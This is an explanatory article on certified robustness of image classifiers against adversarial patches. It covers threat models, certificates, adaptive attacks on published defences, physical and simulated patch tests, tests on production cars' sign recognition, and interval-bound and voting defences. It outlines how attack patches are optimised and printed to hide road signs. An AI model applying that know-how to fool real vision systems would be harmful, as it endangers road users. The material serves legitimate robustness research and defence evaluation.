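# Certified robustness of image-recognition models against adversarial patches and distribution shift

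## What does it mean to certify an image classifier?

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee about how a machine-learning model behaves when someone tampers with its input. In image recognition, the guarantee is usually that no alteration of a stated kind to a particular photograph can change the label the model returns. Researchers began to look for such guarantees after they found that deliberate changes to an image, some too small to see, can make an otherwise accurate model give a wrong answer with high confidence. An adversarial patch is a small region of the image in which the attacker controls every pixel. Patches stand out among these changes because anyone with a printer can make one, for instance as a sticker for a road sign.

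### Classifiers, adversarial examples and patches

An image classifier is a function F that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, consists of 150,528 numbers, because each of its 50,176 pixels has three colour intensities, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. ImageNet, the photograph collection that is the main benchmark in this field, has 1,000 labels, including "banana" and "toaster". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute a score for every label through many layers of arithmetic and return the label with the highest score. Training on labelled examples makes the highest-scoring label correct for most ordinary photographs, but it doesn't firmly limit how much the scores can change when someone deliberately alters part of the image.

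An adversarial example is an input that exploits this. In the classic version, the attacker changes every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. The attacker uses the gradient of the network's scores to find which direction of change in each pixel favours a wrong label, then takes many small steps in that direction. Computing the gradient directly requires knowledge of the network's structure and parameters. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) calls an attack with that knowledge white-box and one without it black-box. It also separates targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label, from untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label.

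Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the change be invisible. They replaced part of the image with a printed pattern, optimised over many photographs, positions, sizes and rotations so that a single sticker would work in scenes the attacker had never seen. In their demonstration, the network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker on the table, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster worked far less well, so the effect did not come simply from adding a second object. Brown and colleagues argued that an attacker often doesn't need to hide the change, because many systems run without a person checking each input, and a person who did notice the sticker might take it for art.

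### The patch threat model

A threat model is the exact set of changes that the defender assumes an attacker can make. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, write the one for patches as follows. Let x be the original image. Let r be a grid of zeros and ones with the same width and height, with zeros inside the patch and ones everywhere else, and let R be the collection of all regions the attacker may choose. The attacker can then produce any image in the set

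A(x) = { r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x′ : r in R, x′ any image },

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The term r ⊙ x keeps the original image outside the patch. The other term fills the patch with whatever the attacker likes, without any limit on how strongly the new pixels differ from the old ones. R normally contains every position in the frame, including those on top of the object.

The patch is usually one square covering 2% of a 224 by 224 image, which is 32 by 32 pixels. It has 193 × 193 = 37,249 possible positions. At each position, its 1,024 pixels can take any of 256 levels for each of three colours, so the number of possible patterns has about 7,400 digits. Nobody can establish robustness by trying them all. The setting has changed little in five years. *CertMask* (2025), a defence, reports results for squares of 1%, 2% and 3% at any position and with any content.

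A guarantee against square patches of a given size also covers any smaller or irregular patch that fits inside the square, because an attacker who can change every pixel in the square can also leave some unchanged. It does not cover a slightly larger patch, two separate patches, or a patch combined with a faint change to the rest of the image. The defender must choose the size in advance, and the proof's relevance depends on how well that size matches the patches attackers use.

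### Certificates and what they measure

A certificate is a proof, for one image, that no attack inside the threat model can change the defended result. Let D be the defended classifier, which includes the network and any processing the defence adds. For an image x with true label y, the strongest form of certificate proves that D(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x), the set of images the threat model allows an attacker to produce from x. Unlike a test, this proof covers adaptive attackers, who know the model and the defence and design the attack against both, as well as attack methods that nobody has invented yet.

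Papers in this field report both clean accuracy and certified accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the defended model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which it also has a certificate. The model will classify at least that share correctly under any attack within the threat model, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. Accuracy measured under an actual attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, since a stronger attack might reduce it further.

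The two bounds can lie far apart. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied the PatchCleanser defence to 2,000 photographs of German road signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. A normally trained network inside the defence had a clean accuracy of 96.1%, a certified accuracy of 4.8%, and an accuracy of 74.6% under the patches they generated. Its accuracy against the worst possible patches therefore lay between 4.8% and 74.6%. The 74.6% was a loose upper bound because they had optimised the patches against the network without the defence. After they retrained the network on signs with parts blanked out, certified accuracy rose to 60.0% and accuracy under the generated patches to 85.7%, but clean accuracy fell to 93.7%, so a comparison based only on clean accuracy would have favoured the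 first network.

The 95% of signs left without a certificate were not necessarily all open to attack. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) discusses two relevant properties of a certification method together. A sound method never issues a false certificate, and a complete method never refuses a true one. Most practical methods are sound but incomplete. When one refuses a certificate, Li, Xie and Li (2020) point out in *SoK*, either the image is vulnerable or the method is too loose to prove otherwise. Completeness is hard to achieve because, as they note, the exact check for small changes spread over the whole image is NP-complete, so no known algorithm for it stays fast as the input grows. Giving up completeness lowers certified accuracy somewhat, but the certificates would be worthless without soundness.

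Some methods relax soundness by a small, known amount. Li and colleagues call a method deterministic if it always withholds a certificate when a successful attack exists, and probabilistic if it does so with probability at least 1 − α, where the user sets α beforehand, for example at 0.1%. PatchCleanser is deterministic because it checks a finite list of partly blanked copies of the image, without random sampling. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and derives a guarantee from the vote, is probabilistic because an unlucky sample of copies can give a misleading vote. α limits the chance of such a sample, regardless of the attacker's skill. With α at 0.1%, a method that examined 10,000 vulnerable images could issue about ten false certificates on average.

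### Why researchers wanted proofs

Early defences against patches tried to clean the image before the network classified it, and their test results were encouraging. Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, used a saliency map, which records how strongly each pixel influences the network's answer. A patch that dominates the answer appears on the map as a dense cluster, and the defence blanks out that part of the image. For untargeted patches covering 2% of the image, it restored the right answer in 63% of successful attacks on the VGG-19 network, but it also lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 74.2% to 65.4%.

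*Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) uses a different sign of an adversarial patch, the sharp jumps in value that tend to occur between neighbouring pixels inside it. The defence measures these jumps, finds the blocks of the image where they are densest, and darkens each pixel there in proportion to its jump. Without the defence, a 42 by 42 pixel patch, covering about 2% of a 299 by 299 image, cut the network's accuracy from 75.6% to 11.0%. With smoothing, accuracy was 70.9% under the same attack and 71.1% on clean images.

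Both papers considered attackers who know about the defence. Hayes showed that an attacker could get round the watermarking defence by scattering the altered 2% of pixels over the whole image instead of packing them together, which cut the recovery rate for targeted attacks from 98.0% to 4.6%. Scattered pixels fall outside the patch threat model, however, so this left open whether a true patch could do the same. Naseer and colleagues tried an attack that runs the image through the defence as usual but skips the defence when computing gradients. It succeeded on 18% of images, compared with 88% when there was no defence, and they concluded that smoothing was by far the most resistant of the methods they compared.

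Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, rebuilt both defences on the same networks and attacked them with the iterative fast gradient sign method, a standard attack that repeatedly nudges each pixel up or down according to the sign of its gradient. They allowed patches only in the corners of the image, which made the attack harder. When the attack ignored the defence, it roughly reproduced the published results. They then adapted the attack to each defence. For digital watermarking, they used the gradient shortcut that Naseer and colleagues had tried on smoothing. For smoothing, they computed gradients through the smoothing step itself. The table gives the accuracy that remained on ImageNet.

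| Defence | Attack takes the defence into account | 42 × 42 patch | 52 × 52 patch | 60 × 60 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradients smoothing | no | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Local gradients smoothing | yes | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking | no | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital watermarking | yes | 13% | 8% | 5% |

Naseer and colleagues reported their results accurately, but their attack was weak, probably because it discarded gradient information that the smoothing step would have supplied. A weak attack makes any defence look strong. Chiang and colleagues concluded that a defender needs a lower bound on robustness, and they built the first certified defence against patches by tracking the range of values that each part of the network could take.

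Defences against other adversarial examples have also been broken repeatedly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen recent defences whose inventors had attempted adaptive attacks of their own. By 2025, later analysis had shown over thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how well AI agents can break such defences. The conference version of that paper (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that its best ensemble of agents broke 37% of the real-world defences without human help. Agents have improved a great deal since, so a defender can no longer count on a shortage of skilled attackers.

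*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven patch defences for detectors, which locate objects as well as name them. Adaptive attacks substantially bypassed existing defences, but those with complex or random components held up relatively well. These may still fail against an untested attack. Zheng and colleagues also note that certified defences work only for a patch size and number fixed beforehand, so an attacker can look for patches outside those known limits.

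### Stable, correct and safe

Readers can easily confuse three different claims about a certified model: that its prediction is stable, that its prediction is correct, and that the system using it is safe.

Stability means that the answer stays the same across the whole threat model, whether or not it is right. A program that returned "toaster" for every photograph would qualify for a stability certificate on every image. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) state in *MRCert* that their theory covers robustness, not correctness, and they assume that the model labels the clean image correctly.

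Certifying that a classifier's prediction is correct requires the true label, which is available only for test images. Xiang and colleagues therefore certify only labelled images and state that they offer no guarantee for individual images in the wild. A car's camera, for example, receives no label with a road sign. A certified accuracy of 60% on a test set can be used to estimate the share of similar signs that the classifier will read correctly under attack, but not to determine whether it will read the next sign correctly.

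An attacker can exploit the fact that a stable label is not always correct. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the "Shadow Attack", which targets certificates for small changes over the whole image. The attacker alters the picture by more than the certified amount, but in a way that people still don't notice, until the altered picture receives a certificate for the wrong label. The certificate may still be sound, because it guarantees only that the label is stable under small changes to the altered picture.

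Safety depends on the whole system and its surroundings, including how often attackers use patches larger than the certified size, what the vehicle does with the classifier's labels, and whether other sensors or a driver can catch an error. A car that reads a stop sign correctly may still fail to stop in time if its brakes respond late, and a misread sign may do no harm at an empty junction. Certified accuracy can therefore support an argument about safety, but the argument also needs evidence about the rest of the system and the conditions it operates in.

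Many failures in use also involve no attacker. Suppose developers test a phone app for identifying garden plants on photographs from June, but in November its users photograph bare stems in poor light through a wet lens. This difference between the images a model was tested on and those it receives in use is called distribution shift. Patch certificates for the June photographs remain true, since each concerns one image and its patched versions. But certified accuracy is the share of the June photographs that the app classifies correctly and can certify, and that share may be much lower for the November photographs. Separate methods bound a model's accuracy when its images drift by a stated amount, and they need their own assumptions about how the images may change.

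## How are models tested with adversarial patches, and what do the tests show?

Unlike a certificate, which covers every patch of a stated size, a test requires making a specific patch, so its result depends on how effective that patch is and how closely the test matches what a camera would see. Patches that work well in edited photographs often fail when printed, and most of those that researchers have tried on production cars had no effect.

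### How researchers make a test patch

A patch that fools a model from one camera position may fail from another, because turning it, moving it away or changing the light alters the pixels that reach the model. Researchers therefore optimise a patch over many simulated views at once. The method's name is expectation over transformation, and Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *APRICOT*, write it as

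p̂ = arg min over p of E[ L( f(t(x, p)), y′ ) ].

Here p is the patch, x a photograph, f the model and y′ the answer the attacker wants. The transformation t inserts the patch into the photograph at a random position, size and rotation, often with random changes in brightness and contrast. The loss L is small when the model gives y′, and E is the average over photographs and transformations. A computer inserts a trial pattern into a batch of photographs, calculates how each patch pixel affects the average loss, adjusts the pixels slightly to reduce it, and repeats. To hide an object, the attacker minimises the detector's confidence that the object is there.

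Patches optimised only for this loss are often hard to print. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) describes two common penalties that researchers add to the loss. Total variation measures the colour differences between neighbouring pixels, so penalising it favours smooth patterns that printers and cameras can reproduce. The non-printability score penalises colours that the printer can't match. Fine patterns also blend together as the camera moves back, because each of its pixels averages over a larger area of the patch. Bagley and colleagues try to prevent this by building patches from larger blocks of uniform colour.

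### Pasted and photographed patches

The easiest test pastes a finished patch into stored photographs and counts the model's errors. It can cover thousands of images, and anyone can repeat it exactly. It should include a plain patch of the same size as a control, because covering part of an object can alone cause errors. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, ran this test with three detectors on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They measured average precision, which rewards a detector for finding objects and penalises false reports; a perfect score is 100%. The detectors averaged 54.2% with grey patches and 28.3% with optimised ones, so the pattern itself lowered the score by 25.9 points. Zhu and colleagues also tried their patches in a driving simulator and in real scenes, but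 they published only example pictures from those tests, without success rates, so readers can't tell how much of the effect remained after printing.

Braunegg and colleagues printed 60 patches, each designed to make one of three detectors report an object that wasn't there, such as an apple or a person. Twenty volunteers took 1,011 phone photographs of the patches in public places, at varied distances and angles. For comparison, the researchers pasted the same patches into images from the COCO dataset. Patches made for Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, caused it to report the intended object in 50% of the pasted images but only 17% of the volunteers' photographs. It reported some false object at the patch in 89% of the pasted images and 43% of the photographs. Detectors other than the one a patch was made for reported the intended object in at most 14% of the photographs.

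This drop may be due more to patch size than to printing. The pasted patches filled 5% to 25% of the image, while the photographed ones generally filled about 2%. Among Faster R-CNN patches that filled less than 10% of the picture, the intended object appeared in 7% of pasted images and 15% of photographs, so the difference in size could explain the whole fall in targeted success. A gap remained for false objects of any kind, which appeared in 80% of pasted images and 41% of photographs, but the photographed patches were probably smaller even within this group. APRICOT gives a fair idea of how often such patches work in ordinary snapshots, but it can't separate the effects of printing, light, angle and distance, because the volunteers varied them all together.

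Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, pasted digital patches into real street photographs as realistically as they could. For each of 14,651 road signs, they estimated the sign's tilt towards the camera and gave the patch the same perspective. They also matched the lighting by replacing the patch's pixel values P with αP + β, where α sets the contrast and β the brightness. To choose and check these corrections, they photographed 11 signs with and without a printed patch, each in four scenes with different lighting, then compared the printed patch with the digital one in each of the 44 pairs of photographs.

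In tests by Hingun and colleagues, a 10-inch square patch, optimised with full knowledge of the detector, raised the share of signs missed or misread by 11 to 18 percentage points across three undefended detectors. Two patches of 10 by 20 inches raised that share to 50–73%, but they covered much of the sign. The researchers also ran a simpler test common in earlier work, which puts the patch on a drawing of a sign and pastes it over random backgrounds. On a version of the benchmark with 11 sign types, the small patch succeeded against Faster R-CNN on 73% of drawn signs and 39% of real ones. Results on drawn signs also poorly predicted which sign types were most vulnerable. Lighting made the largest difference. Without the lighting correction, the success rate was 14 percentage points higher for Faster R-CNN and 23 points higher for another detector, YOLOF. Much of the apparent strength of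 pasted patches therefore comes from their being brighter and higher in contrast than a real sticker on the same sign would be.

Each real photograph records a single position, distance and lighting condition, so repeating the experiment from hundreds of positions takes a lot of work, and doing so near traffic would also be dangerous. Bagley and colleagues reduce the work by showing patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures, so they can repeat the same pose, position and size for every patch. This makes the test easier to repeat but somewhat less realistic, because a lit screen differs from a printed sticker.

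### Simulators and reconstructed scenes

In a simulator, testers can move the camera by a few centimetres, change the weather and repeat the run as often as needed. They usually use CARLA, an open-source virtual city for developing automated driving. However, Hingun and colleagues point out that varied simulated scenes take much labour to build and still look unrealistic. A success rate measured in CARLA may not hold at a particular real junction, and simulation alone cannot show whether it does.

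In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) instead built virtual copies of real places. They photographed an object and its surroundings from many sides and reconstructed the scene with Gaussian splatting. This technique represents a scene as many small blobs, each with its own position, shape, opacity and colour, so that a computer can draw the scene from viewpoints where no camera stood. They then chose one photograph, the anchor view, and made a patch for it with existing methods.

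Adding that patch to the cloud was the hard part, because only the anchor view shows what the patched object should look like. Many arrangements of blobs look right from there but wrong from elsewhere, for instance because the patch floats in front of the sign. Yuan and Zhang recoloured the blobs on the object's surface and added new ones close to it for fine detail. They penalised any change outside the patch, in the anchor view and in others. They could then draw the patched scene from thousands of positions and run the model on each picture.

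They report the outcome as an operational envelope. Let θ be a viewing condition, which consists of the camera's orientation, its position relative to the object, and its zoom and image centring. Let S(θ) be 1 if the attack succeeds under that condition and 0 if it fails. The envelope is

E = { θ in Θ : S(θ) = 1 },

where Θ is the set of all conditions under study. A single success rate of 30% could describe a patch that works occasionally from everywhere or one that works reliably from straight ahead and nowhere else. The envelope distinguishes the two, and a driver approaching a sign would care about the difference.

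To check the method, Yuan and Zhang printed patches and attached them to seven objects (three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder). They had about 305 images per scene and rendered the virtual scene from the same camera positions as the photographs of the patched object. As a baseline, they warped the flat patch to fit each view and pasted it onto the rendered scene. The patches succeeded in 45.26% of the real photographs, 45.96% of the AdvScene renderings and 51.72% of the pasted images. Yuan and Zhang define agreement as 100% minus the difference between the simulated and real success rates, which gives 99.30% for AdvScene and 93.54% for pasted patches.

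Those two percentages make both methods look more accurate than they are, because they compare overall averages, where overestimates for some views cancel underestimates for others. A program that ignored the pictures and declared success at random 45% of the time would also score above 99%. Comparing results by distance and angle is a much harder test.

| Distance | Viewing angle | Success in real photographs | Success in AdvScene | Success with pasted patch |
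|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 1 m | under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
| under 1 m | over 45° | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1–3 m | under 15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 53.4% | 47.2% |
| 1–3 m | over 45° | 66.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| over 3 m | under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
| over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |

AdvScene is still more accurate overall, with an average error of about 6 percentage points over the eight rows, compared with 19 for pasted patches. Pasting did worst on close, oblique views, where it predicted success about 60% of the time but the real patch almost never worked. According to Yuan and Zhang, this is because a pasted patch keeps the front-facing appearance that a real patch loses when the camera sees it from the side. Beyond 3 metres, however, AdvScene overestimated success by 15 to 17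 points and did worse than pasting. The object covers few pixels at that range, so small errors in the reconstruction probably matter more. Yuan and Zhang base their main conclusions on nearer views. The real success rate for oblique views at 1 to 3 metres is oddly high. There were only seven objects, so a row may mostly reflect whichever of them supplied its photographs.

Yuan and Zhang then applied the method to 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of everyday objects filmed from many sides, and to 28 scenes with road signs from Waymo's driving recordings. For each scene they rendered 2,457 views, varying one of nine camera settings at a time. On CO3D, patches aimed at a particular wrong label worked best near the anchor view, and their success dropped sharply as the camera moved away. Patches that only had to cause some error, or to hide the object from a detector, worked over a wider range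 of views but also weakened with distance from the anchor. For those patches, they subtracted the failure rate without a patch from the failure rate with one on the same views, because a model may miss even an unpatched object from a difficult angle. Rolling the camera about its viewing direction had little effect, since it leaves the visible shape and size of the patch almost unchanged.

On the Waymo scenes, the effect of patches meant to hide objects fell faster and unevenly as the camera moved. A roadside sign is to one side of the car, so the view of it becomes more oblique when the camera moves one way but not the other. The study's two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, also had different envelopes for the same views. A result for one detector from one position is therefore a poor guide to results for another detector, or even for the same detector a few metres further along the road.

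Yuan and Zhang also varied how they made the patches. Patches optimised without random transformations had almost no effect away from the anchor view. Geometric transformations, such as rotation, scale and perspective, accounted for most of the improvement, while simulated blur and camera noise did almost nothing on their own. The penalties for unprintable colours and roughness barely changed the envelope. But these comparisons used rendered images, not printed patches, so they can't show how much the printability penalty helps a real sticker.

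These envelopes describe particular patches, each optimised from one view. An attacker who photographed the object from many sides could optimise a patch for all those views and might get a wider envelope. Yuan and Zhang also left out weather, shadows, reflections and motion blur, any of which could help or hinder an attack.

### Do rankings of defences carry over to printed patches?

Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defences for object detectors. Their tests included adaptive attacks but began with patches pasted into photographs. They used 13 attack methods to make 94 patches against 11 detectors, then inserted the patches into photographs from COCO and a collection of pedestrian pictures, which gave 94,000 images. Without a defence, average precision for people was 30.7%, averaged over detectors and patches that hide people. NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard each raised it to about 76%. Their worst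 results differed more, at 55.8% for NutNet, 46.9% for NAPGuard and 41.0% for PAD. PAD also needed about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving vehicle.

Some earlier evaluations scored a defence by how accurately it located the patch. Zheng and colleagues found this misleading. NAPGuard located patches far more accurately than the other defences, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating them. Disrupting part of a patch can be enough to protect a detector, and removing a patch can do harm if the defence also removes the person wearing it.

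The physical test used 540 frames of 30 printed patches, taken with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, under five light levels and at angles up to 90 degrees to either side. The attacks weakened with distance, and average precision rose from about 60% at close range to 85% at 9 metres. The defences scored 30% to 50% lower when the patch was within about 30 degrees of facing the camera than at other angles. Brighter light weakened the attacks and improved the defences.

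Most defences that had done well on pasted patches also did well in the physical test, including NAPGuard and local gradients smoothing. PAD was the exception. Many other defences overtook it because it often misidentified people as patches, which caused the error it was meant to prevent. The physical ranking is coarse because each patch had an average of 18 frames to cover every combination of distance, light and angle.

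The defences worked less well against patches made to look like natural pictures, such as a dog, and most barely improved average precision. These patches were also much weaker to begin with, which left less for a defence to restore. Without any defence, average precision stayed above 71% under two such attacks, compared with 34% to 44% under three conventional ones. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difficulty to training data with too few such patches. When they retrained three defences on their larger set, average precision rose by about 15 points, including gains on two types of patch that the set left out.

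### Tests on production cars

A car's software combines several seconds of camera frames before it displays a sign or adjusts the speed. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether patches could defeat this whole process in four recent car models from best-selling US brands. They drove each car at 5 miles per hour across an empty rooftop car park towards a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign that carried a patch designed to hide it. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

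The researchers couldn't inspect the cars' software, so they optimised the patches against two publicly available detectors, using three published attack methods, and hoped that the effect would transfer. One car recognised both kinds of sign and the others only one, which made five pairs of car and sign. With two detectors and three methods for each pair, there were 30 combinations, and the researchers ran each one three times. Two combinations, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 never succeeded. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to unfamiliar models.

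Three runs are so few that even if all of them fail, the true success rate could be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. Wang and colleagues argue that a high hidden rate is unlikely because each approach gives the car many chances to detect the sign and no combination produced mixed results. Their estimate of how widely the findings apply is less convincing. They estimate that the findings cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but they counted all the cars sold by five brands and drove only one model from each of four.

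Because the success rate was low, the researchers looked for features of the cars that protect against hiding attacks. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Their systems had stored the sign and its location, and they deleted the record only after the car had passed that location. Ordinary tracking software keeps an object in memory for at most about three seconds.

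Such a memory changes what an attacker has to achieve. Divide the approach to a sign into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to register what it sees, and let f₁ to fₘ be the attack's success rates in them. A patch that hides a real sign must work in every stretch, because one correct detection puts the sign into memory. A poster that imitates a sign needs to work in only one. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate the chances of success for the whole system as

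hiding: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing: 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ).

If each attack has a 50% success rate in each of five stretches, the hiding attack succeeds overall 3% of the time and the appearing attack 97%. The usual measure, an average over frames, would give 50% for both.

They printed patches from the three published hiding methods, tested them outdoors against detectors that the attacker knew fully, and applied the formula. Success fell from 57% to 7% for the first method, from 87% to 45% for the second and from 48% to 5% for the third. The second method also had a version that imitates a stop sign. This version worked in only about a third as many frames as the hiding version, but its success rate reached 88% when memory was taken into account. Ranking attacks by frame averages can therefore reverse their order, and a defence that stops fake signs most of the time may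 still let nearly all of them into memory.

The multiplication assumes that success in one stretch is independent of success in the next. The patch, the light and the detector stay the same throughout an approach, so successes probably cluster, and the formula may overstate how hard hiding is. Memory alone also can't explain the results on the cars. All six combinations tried on the one car without memory failed, and the car that two patches defeated had memory. Other differences between the systems, which outsiders can't examine, must matter too.

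### What a failed attack leaves open

All these results depend on which patches the testers tried. A successful patch proves that an image is vulnerable, but an image that withstands every tested patch may still be vulnerable to another. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, whereas certified accuracy is a lower bound. Further testing can lower the upper bound but cannot raise the lower one.

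Hingun and colleagues' results show how much the upper bound on the same model's robustness can change with the attack used to test it. They retrained their detectors on patched images, which made attacks much less successful. Against the retrained Faster R-CNN, a single small patch for each type of sign succeeded on 5.1% of signs, but a patch optimised separately for each sign succeeded on 16.0%. They describe the second kind of attack as an upper limit on the success of all the others. That would be true if the optimiser found the best possible patch for every sign, but repeated runs can't prove that it did. They also say that the robustness of the retrained models needs more research before anyone can fully rely on it.

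The same caution applies when researchers compare defences by their scores under attack. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, with a single patch per scene, NutNet reached an average precision of 87.4% and the certified detector ObjectSeeker reached 69.2%. Both figures are upper bounds on performance against the worst patch, and NutNet has no lower bound, so the test can't show which defence would do better in that case.

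The two bounds can only be compared if they refer to the same images, defence and threat model. Success rates from a car park or a set of phone pictures don't bound worst-case accuracy on a collection of stored photographs, since the images differ and the attacker can use only what a printer can produce. The road-sign results for PatchCleanser allow the comparison. With the network that Saxena and colleagues retrained, 1,200 of the 2,000 signs had a proof, and the defended model got about 286 wrong under attack. It classified the remaining 514 or so correctly under attack, but they had no proof. Before retraining, there were about 1,400 such signs. An adaptive attack might well succeed on some of the 514. Only a tighter proof, or a model easier to certify, could show that any of them are safe from every patch of that size.

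## How can limiting a patch's influence prove that it fails?

A defender can prove that every patch fails, without testing any, by showing that a patch affects too little of the computation to change the answer. The earliest certified defence tracked how much a patch could change each number the network computes. Later defences classified small regions of the image separately, combined the results by vote, and counted the votes a patch could affect.

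### Carrying bounds through the network

Chiang and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which other researchers had developed for faint changes to the whole image. For a patch at one fixed position, the method allows each pixel inside the patch to take any value from 0 to 1 and keeps every other pixel at its original value. It then calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's output.

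Most layers multiply their inputs by a table of weights W and add constants b. If c holds the midpoints of the input ranges and r holds half their widths, the outputs lie between

W c − |W| r + b and W c + |W| r + b,

where |W| is the table of weights without their minus signs. The signs drop out of this term because uncertainty in an input widens the output range whether its weight is positive or negative. Many networks then replace negative outputs with zero, and the method does the same to both ends of each range. After the last layer, it compares the lowest possible score of the true label with the highest possible score of every other label. If the true label still wins, no patch can succeed at that position.

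A network with two neurons shows how this works and how it can fail. Let x be the value of the one pixel that the patch covers. The first neuron computes u = max(0, x + 0.2), the second computes v = max(0, x), and the true label's lead over its only rival is u − v. The range of x is 0 to 1, with a midpoint and half-width of 0.5, so u lies between 0.2 and 1.2 and v between 0 and 1. The smallest lead these ranges allow is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so the method cannot certify the prediction. Yet the lead is 0.2 for every x, so no patch could succeed. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest u, which requires a black pixel, with the highest v, which requires a white one.

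The ranges also become too wide throughout a real network, because the method treats neurons as independent even though they all depend on the same patch. The excess width carries over from each layer to the next. Chiang and colleagues therefore trained the network on its worst-case leads instead of its ordinary scores, which favours weights that keep the ranges narrow.

This training is slow because every patch position needs its own calculation. In a 32 by 32 pixel image, a 5 by 5 patch has 784 positions. Checking them all once per test image is manageable, but training repeats the checks many times for every image. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, a small network took 45.8 hours to train on one graphics processor (GPU). Using ten random positions at each step cut this to 0.8 hours and lowered certified accuracy from 22.0% to 18.6%. The certificates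 remain sound because the final check still covers every position.

Chiang and colleagues used the time saved to train a larger network, which reached a certified accuracy of 30.3% after 15.4 hours of training, whereas training on all positions would have taken almost 15 days. Its clean accuracy was 47.8%, compared with about 89% for the same network after ordinary training. They also certified this network, trained only on squares, against other shapes of about 25 pixels. Certified accuracy was 30.1% for diamonds, 29.0% for straight lines and 25.1% for the least favourable rectangles. They thought the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet, where both the networks and the number of positions are far larger.

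### Counting the local scores a patch can reach

The next defences changed the network itself to make it easy to count the values a patch could affect. In a convolutional network, the standard design for images at the time, each value depends on a small window of the previous layer, often 3 by 3. The part of the image that can affect a value is called its receptive field. After two 3 by 3 layers, the receptive field is 5 by 5 pixels, and after dozens of layers it may cover the whole image. In a deep network, almost every receptive field in the last layer overlaps the patch, so the patch can alter almost every value there.

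BagNet, a variant of the 50-layer convolutional network ResNet-50, keeps its receptive fields small by shrinking many of the windows to a single pixel. It produces a grid of local scores, each based on a small region of the image, and averages them. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATCHCURE*, give the number of scores that a patch can reach along each side of such a grid:

⌈(m + r − 1) / t⌉,

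where m is the width of the patch, r the width of the receptive field, t the distance between neighbouring fields, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With a 5-pixel patch, 7-pixel fields and a spacing of one pixel, the patch reaches 11 scores along each side. That makes 121 of the 1,024 scores for a CIFAR-10 image. The other 903 stay exactly as they were.

If the network averages its local scores, a patch could raise one score so far that it outweighs all the rest, so counting the affected scores isn't enough. Clipped BagNet prevents this by limiting how large each local score can be. PatchGuard looks for a region with suspiciously high scores and removes it before averaging. BagCert, which Metzen and Yatsura (2021) introduced in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, turns each local score into a vote of 0 or 1 for every label.

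PatchGuard's guarantee depends heavily on the patch size its designers choose. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) reports that a version built for patches covering 2% of an ImageNet picture certified 26.0% of images at that size and none at 3%. A version built for 3% patches certified 19.7% at both sizes.

BagCert's voting scheme allows a simple proof. For each patch position, the proof assumes the worst case, in which the patch removes every vote for the true label within its reach and gives a rival label a vote at every place it reaches. If the patch reaches R places, the rival leads by R votes there, so the true label still wins if it leads by more than R votes in the rest of the grid. BagCert certifies the prediction when this holds for every rival and every patch position. It needs to run the network only once, because running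 totals of the votes make it quick to count them inside any rectangle.

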